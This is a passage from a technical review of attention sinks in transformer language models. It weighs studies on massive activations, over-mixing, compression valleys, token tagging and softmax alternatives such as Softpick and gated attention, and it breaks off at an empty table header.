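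Causation may also run from sinks to massive activations during training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that a sink concentrates gradients as well as attention, because every query that attends to the sink also sends a gradient back to it. A larger hidden state reduces these gradients, so massive activations would limit them. McClendon and colleagues cite a test consistent with this explanation. When a modification called V-scale weakened the gradients through the values, massive activations became smaller but the sinks persisted.

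### Whether the chain starts with variance

Li and colleagues describe the start of the chain in terms of variance. Suppose that the values of different tokens vary independently, with variance $\sigma^2$ in a given channel. The variance of a head's output for token $i$ is then

$$\text{Var}(o_i) = \sigma^2 \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^2$$

The squared attention weights sum to 1 for the first token and to 0.1 for a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens. The lower sum reflects averaging, which cancels much of the variation. Li and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B random tokens and found that the attention output varied far more at the first position than at later positions. The output matrix preserved this difference, which they say activates neuron 7890.

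They tested this with two interventions in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Preventing a token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens turned it into a sink. This agrees with the result of Kiya and colleagues, but it can't show that variance is the cause, because the intervention also stops the token from mixing in other tokens' values.

The second intervention changed the variance without changing the attention pattern. Li and colleagues computed the average value vector $\mu$ in each layer and multiplied the token's deviation from it by a factor $\lambda$:

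$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

As $\lambda$ grew, the token became a strong sink. In a control, the researchers multiplied the whole output by $\lambda$, and no sink formed. They conclude that variance, not vector length, is the critical factor.

The control counts against variance as the cause. Its output, $\lambda o = \lambda\mu + \lambda(o - \mu)$, differs from $o'$ only by the constant $(\lambda - 1)\mu$, so the outputs vary across inputs by exactly the same amount in both cases. Only the intervention changes the output's direction, turning it away from the average. The experiment therefore better fits the description by Sun and colleagues, in which a token triggers amplification when its hidden state points in a particular direction. Variance may still help to explain why the first token's output is so unlike the others.

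Li and colleagues also trained models with 152 million parameters in which an extra RMSNorm rescales the output of each head separately. This lowered the validation loss, averaged over four random seeds, from 2.78 to 2.74. It also largely suppressed the sink and reduced the ratio of the first token's largest entry to its mean entry, averaged over layers, from 83 to 34. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid suppressed the sink too, but raised the loss.

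These results don't isolate the effect of variance either, because rescaling each head also stops a sink from turning that head off. If the sink's value is close to zero, a head's output is about $G\tilde{o}_i$, and dividing it by its own root mean square removes $G$. A sink then can't make the output small, so training is less likely to form one. This may also explain why sinks survive sandwich normalisation, because the extra RMSNorm there rescales the sum of all heads, and a sink can still reduce one head's share of that sum.

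### Weakening a sink and removing it

Shi and colleagues tried to weaken the sink in trained models. Their method, WeMask, sets some channels of the first token to zero before attention, starting with those with the largest learned gain in the normalisation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to follow instructions, either with the mask in place throughout or without it, adding it only afterwards. The table shows average scores on five question-answering benchmarks, in percent.

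| Channels masked | Mask added after fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| 30% | 64.9 | 64.7 |
| 50% | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| 70% | 64.6 | 64.9 |
| 100% | 37.9 | 62.2 |

Partial masking made the sink weaker but did not remove it. Shi and colleagues conclude that sinks are useful and become harmful only when they are too rigid. Masking every channel removed the sink abruptly and lowered the MMLU score from 53.8% to 27.7%. But most of the average drop in scores disappeared when the model trained with the full mask, so much of the drop seems to come from changing a model that had learned to depend on its first token.

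The benefit from weakening the sink is less certain. It is about half a point, and adding the mask to an already fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B slightly lowered its scores on all five benchmarks.

It is also unclear whether WeMask acts on the massive activations, as Shi and colleagues intended. WeMask masks the channels with the largest gains. Masking the channels with the largest values instead lowered accuracy on PIQA from 80.3% to 49.2%, and masking random channels lowered it to 56.0%. If WeMask had removed the massive channels, it should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount. The massive channels therefore probably have small gains, so WeMask leaves them unmasked even when it masks 70% of the hidden state. Similarly, the largest channel in Llama-2-7B had a magnitude of only 1.26 after the gain, although a single dominant entry would be close to 64 before it.

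### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 also has massive activations on its first token, but they arise in another way. The model adds a learned position vector $p_j$ to each token at the start, and its queries include a learned bias $b$. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. Apart from scaling and terms that are the same for every key, the score that token $i$ gives token $j$ is

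$$(W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) + b \cdot (W_K x_j)$$

The second term does not depend on the query, so a token with a large second term attracts attention from every position. In most layers, this term is far larger for the first token than for any other.

The reason lies in the first feed-forward block, which produces massive activations in three channels when it processes the first position vector. The key weights and query bias respond most strongly to these channels. Ran-Milo and colleagues call the sum of the position vector and the block's response to it the effective positional encoding. At the first position, this encoding points in almost the same direction as the signal that the position vector adds through this block (cosine similarity above 0.99). The similarity falls to 0.76 when they include the first layer's attention and normalisation.

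They then changed one part of the model at a time. The table shows the average attention on the first token in layers 4 to 11, for queries in the second half of 40-token inputs. An even split would give the first token about 0.03.

| Change | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
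| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Swap the effective encodings of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors instead | 0.557 |
| Remove the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three massive channels | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 |

This is the most complete causal test of a sink circuit among these studies, because it covers every step and includes controls. The position signal is essential, and the identity of the first token hardly matters. The other parts contribute, but a substantial sink remains when any one of them is removed. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that unidentified parts must also contribute.

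The swap along the raw position vector is a weaker control than it looks. Both swaps change the output of the first feed-forward block, but only the part that lies along the chosen direction. If little of the output lies along the raw position vector, swapping that part changes almost nothing, regardless of what the later layers respond to.

None of the three components is necessary for sinks in general. Sinks form in Llama models, which have no query biases, in models without feed-forward blocks, and in models without position encoding. Each of these examples lacks only some of the components, so they don't prove that a model lacking all three would form a sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures build sinks through different circuits. A fix that targets one component may therefore fail in another model, or the model may learn to build a sink another way during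 training.

In both GPT-2 and Llama, an early feed-forward block writes massive activations into a few channels of the first token, and the key weights turn these into a key that most queries match. GPT-2 identifies the first position through a position vector, while Llama does so through self-attention. The two models also differ in what aligns the queries with the key. Llama has no query bias, so it must use its query weights. Qwen2-7B has query biases, so it might combine parts of both circuits, but none of these studies tested that.

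Even within one model, a traced circuit may not be the only one that can produce a sink. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studied sinks in Mamba-2, which uses a recurrent state instead of softmax attention, and found that almost entirely different sets of heads could reproduce the same causal effect. No comparable test exists for the Llama chain, where researchers have mostly intervened on components they already suspected were involved.

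## Evidence that sinks limit mixing or carry information

Researchers have proposed that, besides switching heads off, sinks may keep tokens' hidden states from becoming too similar, compress the middle layers, mark groups of tokens for later layers, or rescale other values. Some of these roles follow from the implicit gate, but marking tokens does not, because it requires a sink with a substantial value vector, while a good off switch has one near zero.

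### Limiting how much tokens mix

Over many layers, attention can make tokens' hidden states so similar that the model can hardly distinguish them, a problem called over-mixing or oversmoothing. Barbero and colleagues proposed in 2025 that sinks prevent this, because a head that attends to the sink adds little information from other tokens.

A simplified model shows why depth matters. Suppose that there is no causal mask and that each layer adds $g$ times the average hidden state to every token. After $L$ layers, token $i$ has the hidden state

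$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \left((1+g)^L - 1\right)\bar{h}^{(0)}$$

where $\bar{h}^{(0)}$ is the average at the start. With $g = 0.1$ and 32 layers, the average has about 20 times the weight of the token's own initial state. With $g = 0.01$ it has only 0.4 times that weight, but this rises to 1.2 in a model with 80 layers. A deeper model therefore has to mix less in each layer. A sink with a near-zero value reduces $g$ by closing the implicit gate.

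The general argument concerns sensitivity, meaning how much a small change in one token's initial state can alter another token's final state. If the attention weights stay fixed, the chain rule gives the bound

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_i^{(L)}}{\partial h_j^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \bar{A}^{(L)}_{i k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar{A}^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\, \bar{A}^{(1)}_{k_1 j}$$

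Here $\bar{A}$ is the sum of the attention weights of all heads in a layer, plus 1 when both tokens are the same, because the residual stream passes each state on. The constant $C$ limits how much the rest of a layer can amplify a change. The sum covers every path by which a change in token $j$ can reach token $i$. The first token attends only to itself, so no path from a later token runs through it. Attention on the first token therefore reduces the weight on paths between other tokens.

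Barbero and colleagues tested whether sinks limit mixing in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt and measuring how far the change spread. It spread less when the prompt began with BOS, the model's usual sink. However, Gemma 7B's input normally includes BOS, so removing it also makes the input unfamiliar, which could itself make the hidden states less stable.

They also predicted and found stronger sinks in deeper models and in models trained on longer texts. Explanations other than over-mixing could also explain both trends. Larger models in a family differ in width and training as well as depth, and Gu and colleagues found a clear increase in sinks with model size in only one of five families. The off-switch account also predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts, because a head needs a higher sink logit to stay off when there are more tokens.

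### Diagonal attention as an alternative

Súkeník and colleagues question whether over-mixing can explain sinks, because a head can also avoid mixing through diagonal attention, in which each token attends only to itself. Let $W$ be the head's combined value and output matrix and $z_i$ the normalised hidden state of token $i$. The head adds nothing to the token with a zero-value sink and adds $W z_i$ with diagonal attention. In both cases the token receives nothing from other tokens.

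They call a head a hard switch on a token if it outputs zero there, and a soft switch if it may also update the token from its own content. Their equivalence result covers only the hard switch. Under the conditions described earlier for the hidden states and the value matrix, a head outputs zero if and only if it attends to the sink. Sinks and diagonal attention are not equivalent, because they would have the same output only if $W z_i$ were zero, which the condition on the value matrix rules out.

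Which pattern is better depends on whether the extra update $W z_i$ helps later predictions. If it harms them, the sink is better even when it requires larger weights. If it helps, a model with a sink has to produce the same update in a feed-forward block, which also requires weights, so the better pattern is the one with the smaller total weight size.

Besides the copying task, Súkeník and colleagues studied a task in which the tokens of a group share a direction and differ only in a small individual part. Diagonal attention requires large weights here because each query has to match its own key better than the nearly identical keys of its group, whereas a sink doesn't require telling these tokens apart. When they trained single blocks on sequences of 50 tokens, the weight penalty for diagonal attention grew as the tokens became more similar, while the penalty for a sink stayed the same.

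Diagonal attention is nevertheless fairly common among heads that are not sink heads. In Llama 3.1-8B, more than 10% of these heads have it.

The same researchers also tested whether mixing makes hidden states more similar in practice. They gradually shifted a head from diagonal attention to an even spread over all available tokens and measured the average cosine similarity between the states. In theory, a suitable $W$ can push tokens apart faster than attention blends them, but only if the model has a residual stream. In LLaMA3-8B, Gemma 7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B, about half of the heads met a condition under which more even attention always raises similarity, while few met the condition under which more even attention always lowers it. When the researchers replaced the actual attention in LLaMA3-8B with an even spread, similarity rose considerably.

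This supports the first half of the over-mixing account, that trained models need to restrict attention to keep tokens distinct. However, the calculation covers only one attention step and measures similarity rather than prediction quality. Over-mixing alone also cannot explain why models use sinks instead of diagonal attention, though the difference in weight size offers a reason.

### A compressed middle phase

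Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connect sinks with a drop in the variety of hidden states in a model's middle layers. They collect the hidden states of a text in a matrix $X$ with one row per token. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ indicate how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The measure of compression is the entropy of their squared shares:

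$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy is zero if all hidden states lie along one line, and high if they spread over many directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues calculated it for six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems. In the layers where the hidden state of BOS became extremely long, entropy fell and the sink rate rose. Layer-to-layer changes in the length of this hidden state had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later.

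They prove that a long BOS state must lower the entropy. Let $M$ be its squared length, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all other states, and $\alpha$ a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely those states align with BOS. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad p_1 \ge \frac{M/R + \alpha}{M/R + 1}$$

Suppose that BOS is 1,000 times as long as each of 1,023 other states and at right angles to all of them. $M/R$, the squared length of BOS divided by the sum of the others' squared lengths, is then about 978, so at least 99.9% of the total squared length lies along one direction. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is at most 0.015, compared with a maximum possible value of 6.9. Only the ratio of lengths matters. Gemma 7B's states are all long from the start, so it reaches a high ratio by shortening the other tokens' states.

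In this example, the entropy would be close to zero even if the other 1,023 states pointed in completely different directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that $M$ dominates the entropy in the middle layers. Low entropy therefore shows that one token has a huge hidden state, but not that the model has compressed the content of the text. Calculating the entropy without BOS could show whether it has.

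Their ablation provides firmer evidence about the sink. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed what the first feed-forward block adds to BOS and left the rest of the model unchanged. The entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to its usual 0.02. The sink rate dropped from its normal 85% to 100% to zero, and the norm of the BOS vector was at most twice that of other tokens. Yona and colleagues had reduced the BOS norm by zeroing neurons but had not measured attention afterwards. The new result shows that the sink in this trained model depends on the block's output. It does not show whether the massive activations alone are responsible, because the ablation removes everything the block adds to BOS.

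In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, several blocks lengthen the BOS vector, and removing just one block's contribution only partly reduced the compression. In some models the compression disappeared but the sink persisted, so the two effects can occur separately. Similarly, the models that Sun and colleagues trained with altered normalisation had many sink heads but no extreme activations.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues derive a theory of three phases from these measurements. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention is spread widely and mixes information. From there to about 85% of the depth, sinks limit mixing and the measured entropy is low. In the last layers, token vectors become more equal in length, and many heads attend to the previous token or to the current one, which is diagonal attention. The models therefore seem to limit mixing in both ways, with sinks in the middle layers and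 diagonal attention in the last layers.

The theory is also meant to explain why the middle layers provide good embeddings, which are vectors used for tasks such as search and classification. On 32 embedding tasks, performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the layers, while next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layers. This range overlaps with the compressed phase, but the overlap is only a correlation. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar drop in variety at layer 11 of Evo, a model trained on genomes. It recommends layer 10 for embeddings, just before compression fully sets in, though partly because that layer is numerically more stable.

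### Marking groups of tokens

The proposals so far mainly concern the first token. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) accept that this token mainly serves as an off switch or a constant bias, but they propose a different role for sinks later in the text. Such a sink attracts the attention of a group of tokens ("catch"), and its value adds the same vector to all of their hidden states ("tag"). The tokens carry this vector in the residual stream ("release"), where later layers can use it to find the group.

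A sink in the middle of a text can also carry content from the tokens before it. BOS has the same value in every text, so only the set of tokens that attend to it can vary.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan show how tagging could work in a model with two attention layers. The input is a series of numbers containing a separator, and the model must output the average of the numbers after the separator. Each input starts as a vector whose second entry holds the tag. A number $x$ starts as $(x, -1)$, and the separator starts as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large.

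An example input is 0.3, 0.5, separator, 0.2, 0.6, with $s = 20$. The first layer scores tokens by the dot product of their vectors. For 0.2 and 0.6, the separator's score is 20 and the other numbers' scores are below 2, so these two tokens attend almost entirely to the separator, whose value is $(0, 20)$. Their vectors become about $(0.2, 19)$ and $(0.6, 19)$. The two earlier numbers cannot attend to the separator and end up with a tag of 0. The separator also ends up with a tag of 0 because its own value cancels its initial tag.

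In the second layer, the last token's scores depend on the tags and are much higher for the two tagged tokens than for the rest. The head therefore divides its attention evenly between them and outputs their average, 0.4. Here the sink enables a head instead of switching it off, because later attention relies on the sink's large value.

The paper's theorem gives a set of weights that solves the task by tagging, and shows that the result becomes exact as $s$ grows. It does not rule out other weights that solve the task in another way, so it does not prove that the mechanism is necessary for such tasks, as the paper describes it.

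The evidence from a trained language model comes from Phi-3 Medium, where one head in layer 3 had two sinks and its outputs formed two groups according to which sink the tokens attended to. A similar grouping appeared at the input to the feed-forward block in layer 17. The layer 3 result follows almost directly from the attention pattern, since tokens that give nearly all their attention to the same sink receive nearly the same output. The layer 17 result shows that a grouping persists, but tokens in a group may also share other features, such as being in the same part of the text. Neither result shows that later layers use the tag.

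Zhang, Khan and Papyan tried to test this use by compressing the model. They argue that sinks depend on simple, low-rank patterns in the attention weights, which some compression methods destroy. OATS, which stores such patterns separately, preserved sinks that two other methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, lost. After 50% compression, the three versions had similar MMLU scores when the prompt contained no worked examples. With up to five examples, the OATS version scored higher than the other two, and the SparseGPT version did not improve. This fits the idea that tags help a model separate the examples. But the methods also change many other weights, so the tags may not explain the difference.

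Zhang, Khan and Papyan revised the paper later in 2025. The new version, *Attention Sinks*, reports that a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) can recover information from the tags, including whether a statement is true. It also presents a minimal task in which tagging emerges through training, so the mechanism doesn't depend on hand-chosen weights. More heads show the pattern in reasoning models. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

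### Rescaling other values

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outliers, meaning unusually large scores or activations, serve to rescale everything else through normalisation. In softmax attention, this rescaling is the implicit gate. Qiu and colleagues argue that something similar happens in RMSNorm. Most models have a few channels with large values on nearly every token, which they call residual sinks, whereas massive activations occur on only a few tokens.

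Suppose that one channel has the value $a$ and that the squares of all other entries sum to $S$. Compared with $a = 0$, RMSNorm multiplies the other entries by

$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{S + a^2}}$$

This resembles the gate identity, with $S$ replacing $e^{\text{LSE}}$ and $a^2$ replacing $e^{s}$, except for the square root. If the other 4,095 entries have size 1, a channel of size 64 shrinks them to 0.71 and a channel of size 200 shrinks them to 0.30.

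The outlier itself should then contribute little. An attention sink contributes little because its value vector is small, and a residual sink because its learned gain is small. In one model, channel 304 was large on all tokens, but its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed close to 1.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether models need this rescaling by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. Clipping caps the size of every entry in the hidden state. PreAffine multiplies each channel by a learned number before RMSNorm, so the channel can be large inside the normalisation without being large in the residual stream. GatedNorm multiplies the output of RMSNorm by learned factors between 0 and 1.

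| Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clipping at 100 | – | training failed |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping the outliers made ordinary models worse or unstable, but models with gated attention performed only slightly worse even under strict clipping. The outliers therefore seem to matter most when the model has no other way to control the size of attention outputs. PreAffine and GatedNorm also support this account, since both reduced the outliers without making predictions worse. A version of GatedNorm with a single factor per token reduced residual sinks about as much as one with a separate factor for each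 channel, which suggests that the outliers control overall scale. However, most of the differences in loss are small, and the paper reports only one value per setting.

The poor result with DynamicTanh conflicts with the runs by Sun and colleagues, whose DynamicTanh model predicted as well as their baseline and had more sink heads. The learning rate may explain the conflict. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0043, but DynamicTanh converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Sun and colleagues used a baseline rate of 0.0003. So rescaling through RMSNorm may be important for fast, stable training without being essential for a good model. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain why models need rescaling.

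Residual sinks also occur without strong attention sinks. Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, has no prominent massive activations, but one of its channels is large on all tokens. Qiu and colleagues report the same for GPT-OSS, where they found no attention sinks or massive activations. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found BOS sinks in the middle layers of the 20-billion-parameter version. Qiu and colleagues may have missed these sinks because they averaged over all layers.

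### Telling the roles apart

Sinks that switch a head off and sinks that supply information both produce the same column of high weights, so an attention map cannot distinguish them. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, therefore propose also measuring the length of the sink's value vector relative to other tokens' value vectors, and the stable rank of the head's output. The stable rank equals $1/p_1$ in the notation used above for compression, and is close to 1 when all tokens receive nearly the same vector, apart from its size.

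A no-op sink should have a very small value vector. Suppose a head gives the sink at least 90% of its attention, its output has a length of at most 0.05, and no value vector is longer than 1. The sink's value vector can then be no longer than $(0.05 + 0.1)/0.9 \approx 0.17$. A broadcast sink, which sends the same vector to many tokens, should have a value vector of ordinary length, and the head's output should have a stable rank near 1.

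Fesser and colleagues trained small models on tasks that call for a sink either to limit mixing or to carry information. When a head had to output zero for some tokens and copy the rest, the sink's value vector shrank towards zero. When the model had to add a transformed version of one token to all others, the sink's value vector was as long as those of the other tokens. Both kinds of sink also occurred in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, others had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank of about 1.

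They then changed the sinks' values and measured the effect on the model's final hidden states. The table summarises the results in pretrained vision transformers.

| Intervention | No-op sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set the value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the sink value from another image | Little change | Much less change than with an ordinary token's value |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large change | Large change |
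| Remove attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

These interventions confirm that the two measurements separate sinks with different effects. They are also evidence against broadcast sinks carrying information about the image, because a value from another image should then have been disruptive. In the heads that Fesser and colleagues tested, the sink seems to supply mostly a fixed vector, much like a learned bias.

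In vision models trained with gated attention, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. So a model that can switch heads off directly, as gating allows, may still form sinks for another purpose.

The experiments did not include language models. The best comparable evidence for language models comes from Fu and colleagues, who set the first token's value to zero. Their results fit the no-op description in strong sink heads, but not in all heads.

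Switching heads off, limiting mixing and rescaling in softmax are compatible explanations of sinks, because the same gate can produce all three effects. They differ in what could replace a sink. Diagonal attention should work as well as a sink if the only aim is to limit mixing, but not if a head must add nothing. If the model needs precise control over the size of a head's output, partly open gates should matter too, and forcing every gate to be fully open or closed should make the model's predictions worse.

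The same token in the same head cannot serve for both tagging and switching off, because its value would have to be both useful and negligible. The two roles can exist in different heads or on different tokens, as Zhang, Khan and Papyan suggest. In *What Are You Sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) propose another role, in which sinks provide fixed reference points for a stable coordinate system. A sink's nearly constant key could serve this purpose whatever the sink's value, so measuring the value cannot test the proposal.

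Swapping value vectors between texts would be a good test of tagging in language models. If the vector from a full stop indicates that the preceding statement is true, replacing it with one from a false statement should change the model's later answers. If the vector only marks which tokens belong together, the swap should do little harm as long as different groups keep different vectors.

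## What happens when a model gets another way to switch a head off

If heads form sinks only because softmax gives them no other way to do nothing, a model with a built-in off switch for its heads should not form sinks, and it should predict text at least as well as a model without one. Training such models tests the off-switch account more strictly than measuring existing models does, because it changes the supposed cause directly.

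### A key without a value

Gu and colleagues gave each head in their 60-million-parameter models an extra learned key $k^*$ with a value of zero. Every query can attend to this key bias, so it works like a sink token that exists only inside the head:

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{e^{q_i \cdot k^* / \sqrt{d}} + \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

As with an explicit sink logit, the gate identity is exact, but here the logit depends on the query.

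The sink moved to the bias, which had a sink rate of 73.34%, while the first token's rate fell from 18% in the default model to 0.00%. The loss was practically the same (3.72 and 3.73). Many more heads therefore used a sink, perhaps because a dedicated key is easier to learn than one computed from a token's hidden state. In a control model with a learned vector added to each head's output but no extra key, the first token's sink rate stayed at 17.5%, so supplying a constant vector does not seem to be the sink's main function.

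They then gave the bias a fixed value of increasing length, which makes it a worse off switch.

| Length of the bias's value | Sink rate on the bias | Sink rate on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% | 3.72 |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% | 3.72 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% | 3.71 |

As attending to the bias became more disruptive, the heads' attention shifted back to the first token. The trend was the same when the values pointed in another direction. Measurements in trained models show only that sinks tend to have small values, but this experiment shows that heads stop using a sink when its value is large, as the off-switch account predicts.

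Models with key biases also had no massive activations. In the circuit traced in Llama models, massive activations help produce a nearly fixed key, so it makes sense that a head with a learned key doesn't need them.

### Attention without normalisation

A head can also do nothing if its weights don't have to sum to one. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid of each score and left out the division:

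$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \text{sigmoid}(s_{ij})\, v_j$$

In the small models, replacing softmax with unnormalised sigmoid weights cut the sink rate from 18% to 0.4% and slightly improved the loss, from 3.73 to 3.70. Dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum raised the sink rate to 30%, so the normalisation matters more than the exponential function in softmax.

In models with a billion parameters, the sink rate was 45.1% with softmax and 2.5% with the unnormalised sigmoid. To make the rates comparable, the researchers divided the sigmoid models' attention weights by their sum, for the measurement only. The loss was slightly worse with the sigmoid this time, at 3.10 compared with 3.07. With one run for each design, it is hard to tell whether the sigmoid really does worse in larger models.

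Removing the normalisation also removes the competition between tokens. A token with a score of −5 has a sigmoid weight of only 0.007, but a thousand such tokens have a total weight of 6.7. The longer the text, the lower a head's scores for irrelevant tokens must therefore be for it to stay off.

### Changes to the softmax

Other designs keep most of the softmax. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort proposed an early one, clipped softmax, in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023). It stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

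$$A_{ij} = \text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\text{softmax}(s_i)_j + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \gamma \le 0,\ \zeta \ge 1$$

With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, every weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens gives each a weight of 0.01, so its output is zero. A head that still uses a sink no longer needs extreme scores to push the other weights to zero.

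The same paper introduced a gate that multiplies an attention head's output by a sigmoid computed from the current token's hidden state. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this gate reduced both extreme attention and outliers in BERT and vision transformers.

Evan Miller's blog post *Attention Is Off by One* (2023) suggested adding 1 to the softmax denominator:

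$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is equivalent to adding a sink logit fixed at zero, since $e^0 = 1$. A head can then close its gate only by giving all tokens negative scores, and the scores must be more negative for longer texts. With 10,000 equally irrelevant tokens, each needs a score of −9.2 to close the gate halfway. A learned sink logit $b$ lets each head set its own threshold.

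Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, went further and allowed weights of exactly zero:

$$\text{Softpick}(s_i)_j = \frac{\text{ReLU}(e^{s_{ij}} - 1)}{\sum_{m \le i} \left|e^{s_{im}} - 1\right|}$$

Only tokens with positive scores receive attention. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.97, 0.03 and 0. Subtracting 10 from all three scores makes every weight zero and switches the head off, whereas softmax weights would not change.

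Zuhri and colleagues compared several of these designs in models with 340 million parameters trained for 10,000 steps. The sink rates use the usual cut-off of 0.3.

| Attention | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% | 271 |
| Softmax with 1 added | 16.4% | 84 |
| Explicit sink logit | 8.8% | 107 |
| Gated attention | 2.0% | 49 |
| Softpick | 0.0% | 59 |
| Softpick with ReLU in the denominator too | 25.6% | 312 |

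The first token's sink becomes weaker as the head gains more control over its threshold. An explicit sink logit is the same for all queries, so some heads may still need the first token as well. No heads needed it in the models with key biases. The sink rate also overstates the success of designs that change the denominator. If an explicit sink logit takes 75% of the total, a token that receives the remaining 25% still falls below the cut-off of 0.3.

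The last row is surprising if sinks are simply an off switch. In that version, a head can output exactly zero by giving every token a negative score, yet sinks remained common. Heads may need intermediate settings, which a sink provides. Without one, the head is either fully on or fully off, because the weights sum to one whenever at least one score is positive. Alternatively, training may be unable to use this switch well, because tokens with negative scores receive no gradient.

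### Why Softpick did worse in a larger model

Zuhri and colleagues also trained Softpick models for longer, and the sink rate was zero at both sizes. With 340 million parameters, the Softpick model's final training loss was within 0.004 of the softmax model's. With 1.8 billion, the Softpick model's loss was 0.12 higher, and it was less accurate than the softmax model on all four benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, it scored 43.5%, compared with 49.4% for softmax. Both 1.8-billion-parameter models used the same training settings, which may suit softmax better.

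One possible reason is that a token with a very negative score adds almost nothing to a softmax denominator but almost 1 to Softpick's. If one matching token scores 4 and a thousand irrelevant tokens score −3, the match receives 52% of the attention with softmax but only 5% with Softpick. Zuhri and colleagues call this underscoring. A head can avoid it by giving irrelevant tokens scores of exactly zero, but scores that precise are hard to produce.

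The other suspected cause is dead heads. The derivative of a Softpick weight $w_j$ with respect to a score $s_m$, where $D$ is the denominator, is

$$\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial s_m} = \frac{e^{s_m}}{D}\left(\mathbf{1}[j = m]\,\mathbf{1}[s_j > 0] - \text{sign}(s_m)\, w_j\right)$$

The absolute value in the denominator is supposed to let gradients reach tokens with negative scores. But if all scores are negative, all weights are zero, and the scores receive no gradient. The values receive none either, because their gradients are proportional to the weights. The head then learns nothing at that position and can recover only through positions where some token has a positive score. A softmax head that attends mostly to a sink still receives small but nonzero gradients.

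Zuhri and colleagues called a head dead if its output was below $10^{-6}$ on at least 95% of tokens. By the end of training, 9% of heads in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one were dead. Removing these heads raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 20.9 to 21.5 in the larger model, but from 26.5 to 65.4 in the smaller one. The label therefore doesn't fit the smaller model's heads, which must have important effects on a few tokens. Many heads in the larger model do seem to be wasted capacity, although the share of dead heads was still falling when training ended.

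### Gated attention in large training runs

Gated attention leaves the softmax alone and rescales each head's output:

$$o_i' = o_i \odot \text{sigmoid}(W_g\, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the current token's normalised hidden state and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. The gate can have one factor for each channel of the head's output or a single factor for the whole head.

Qiu and colleagues tested this idea in over 30 variants. They used mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, and dense models with 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows results for the mixture-of-experts models after 400 billion tokens of training. The activation values are averages, over all layers, of the largest activation in each layer.

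| Gate | Average gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
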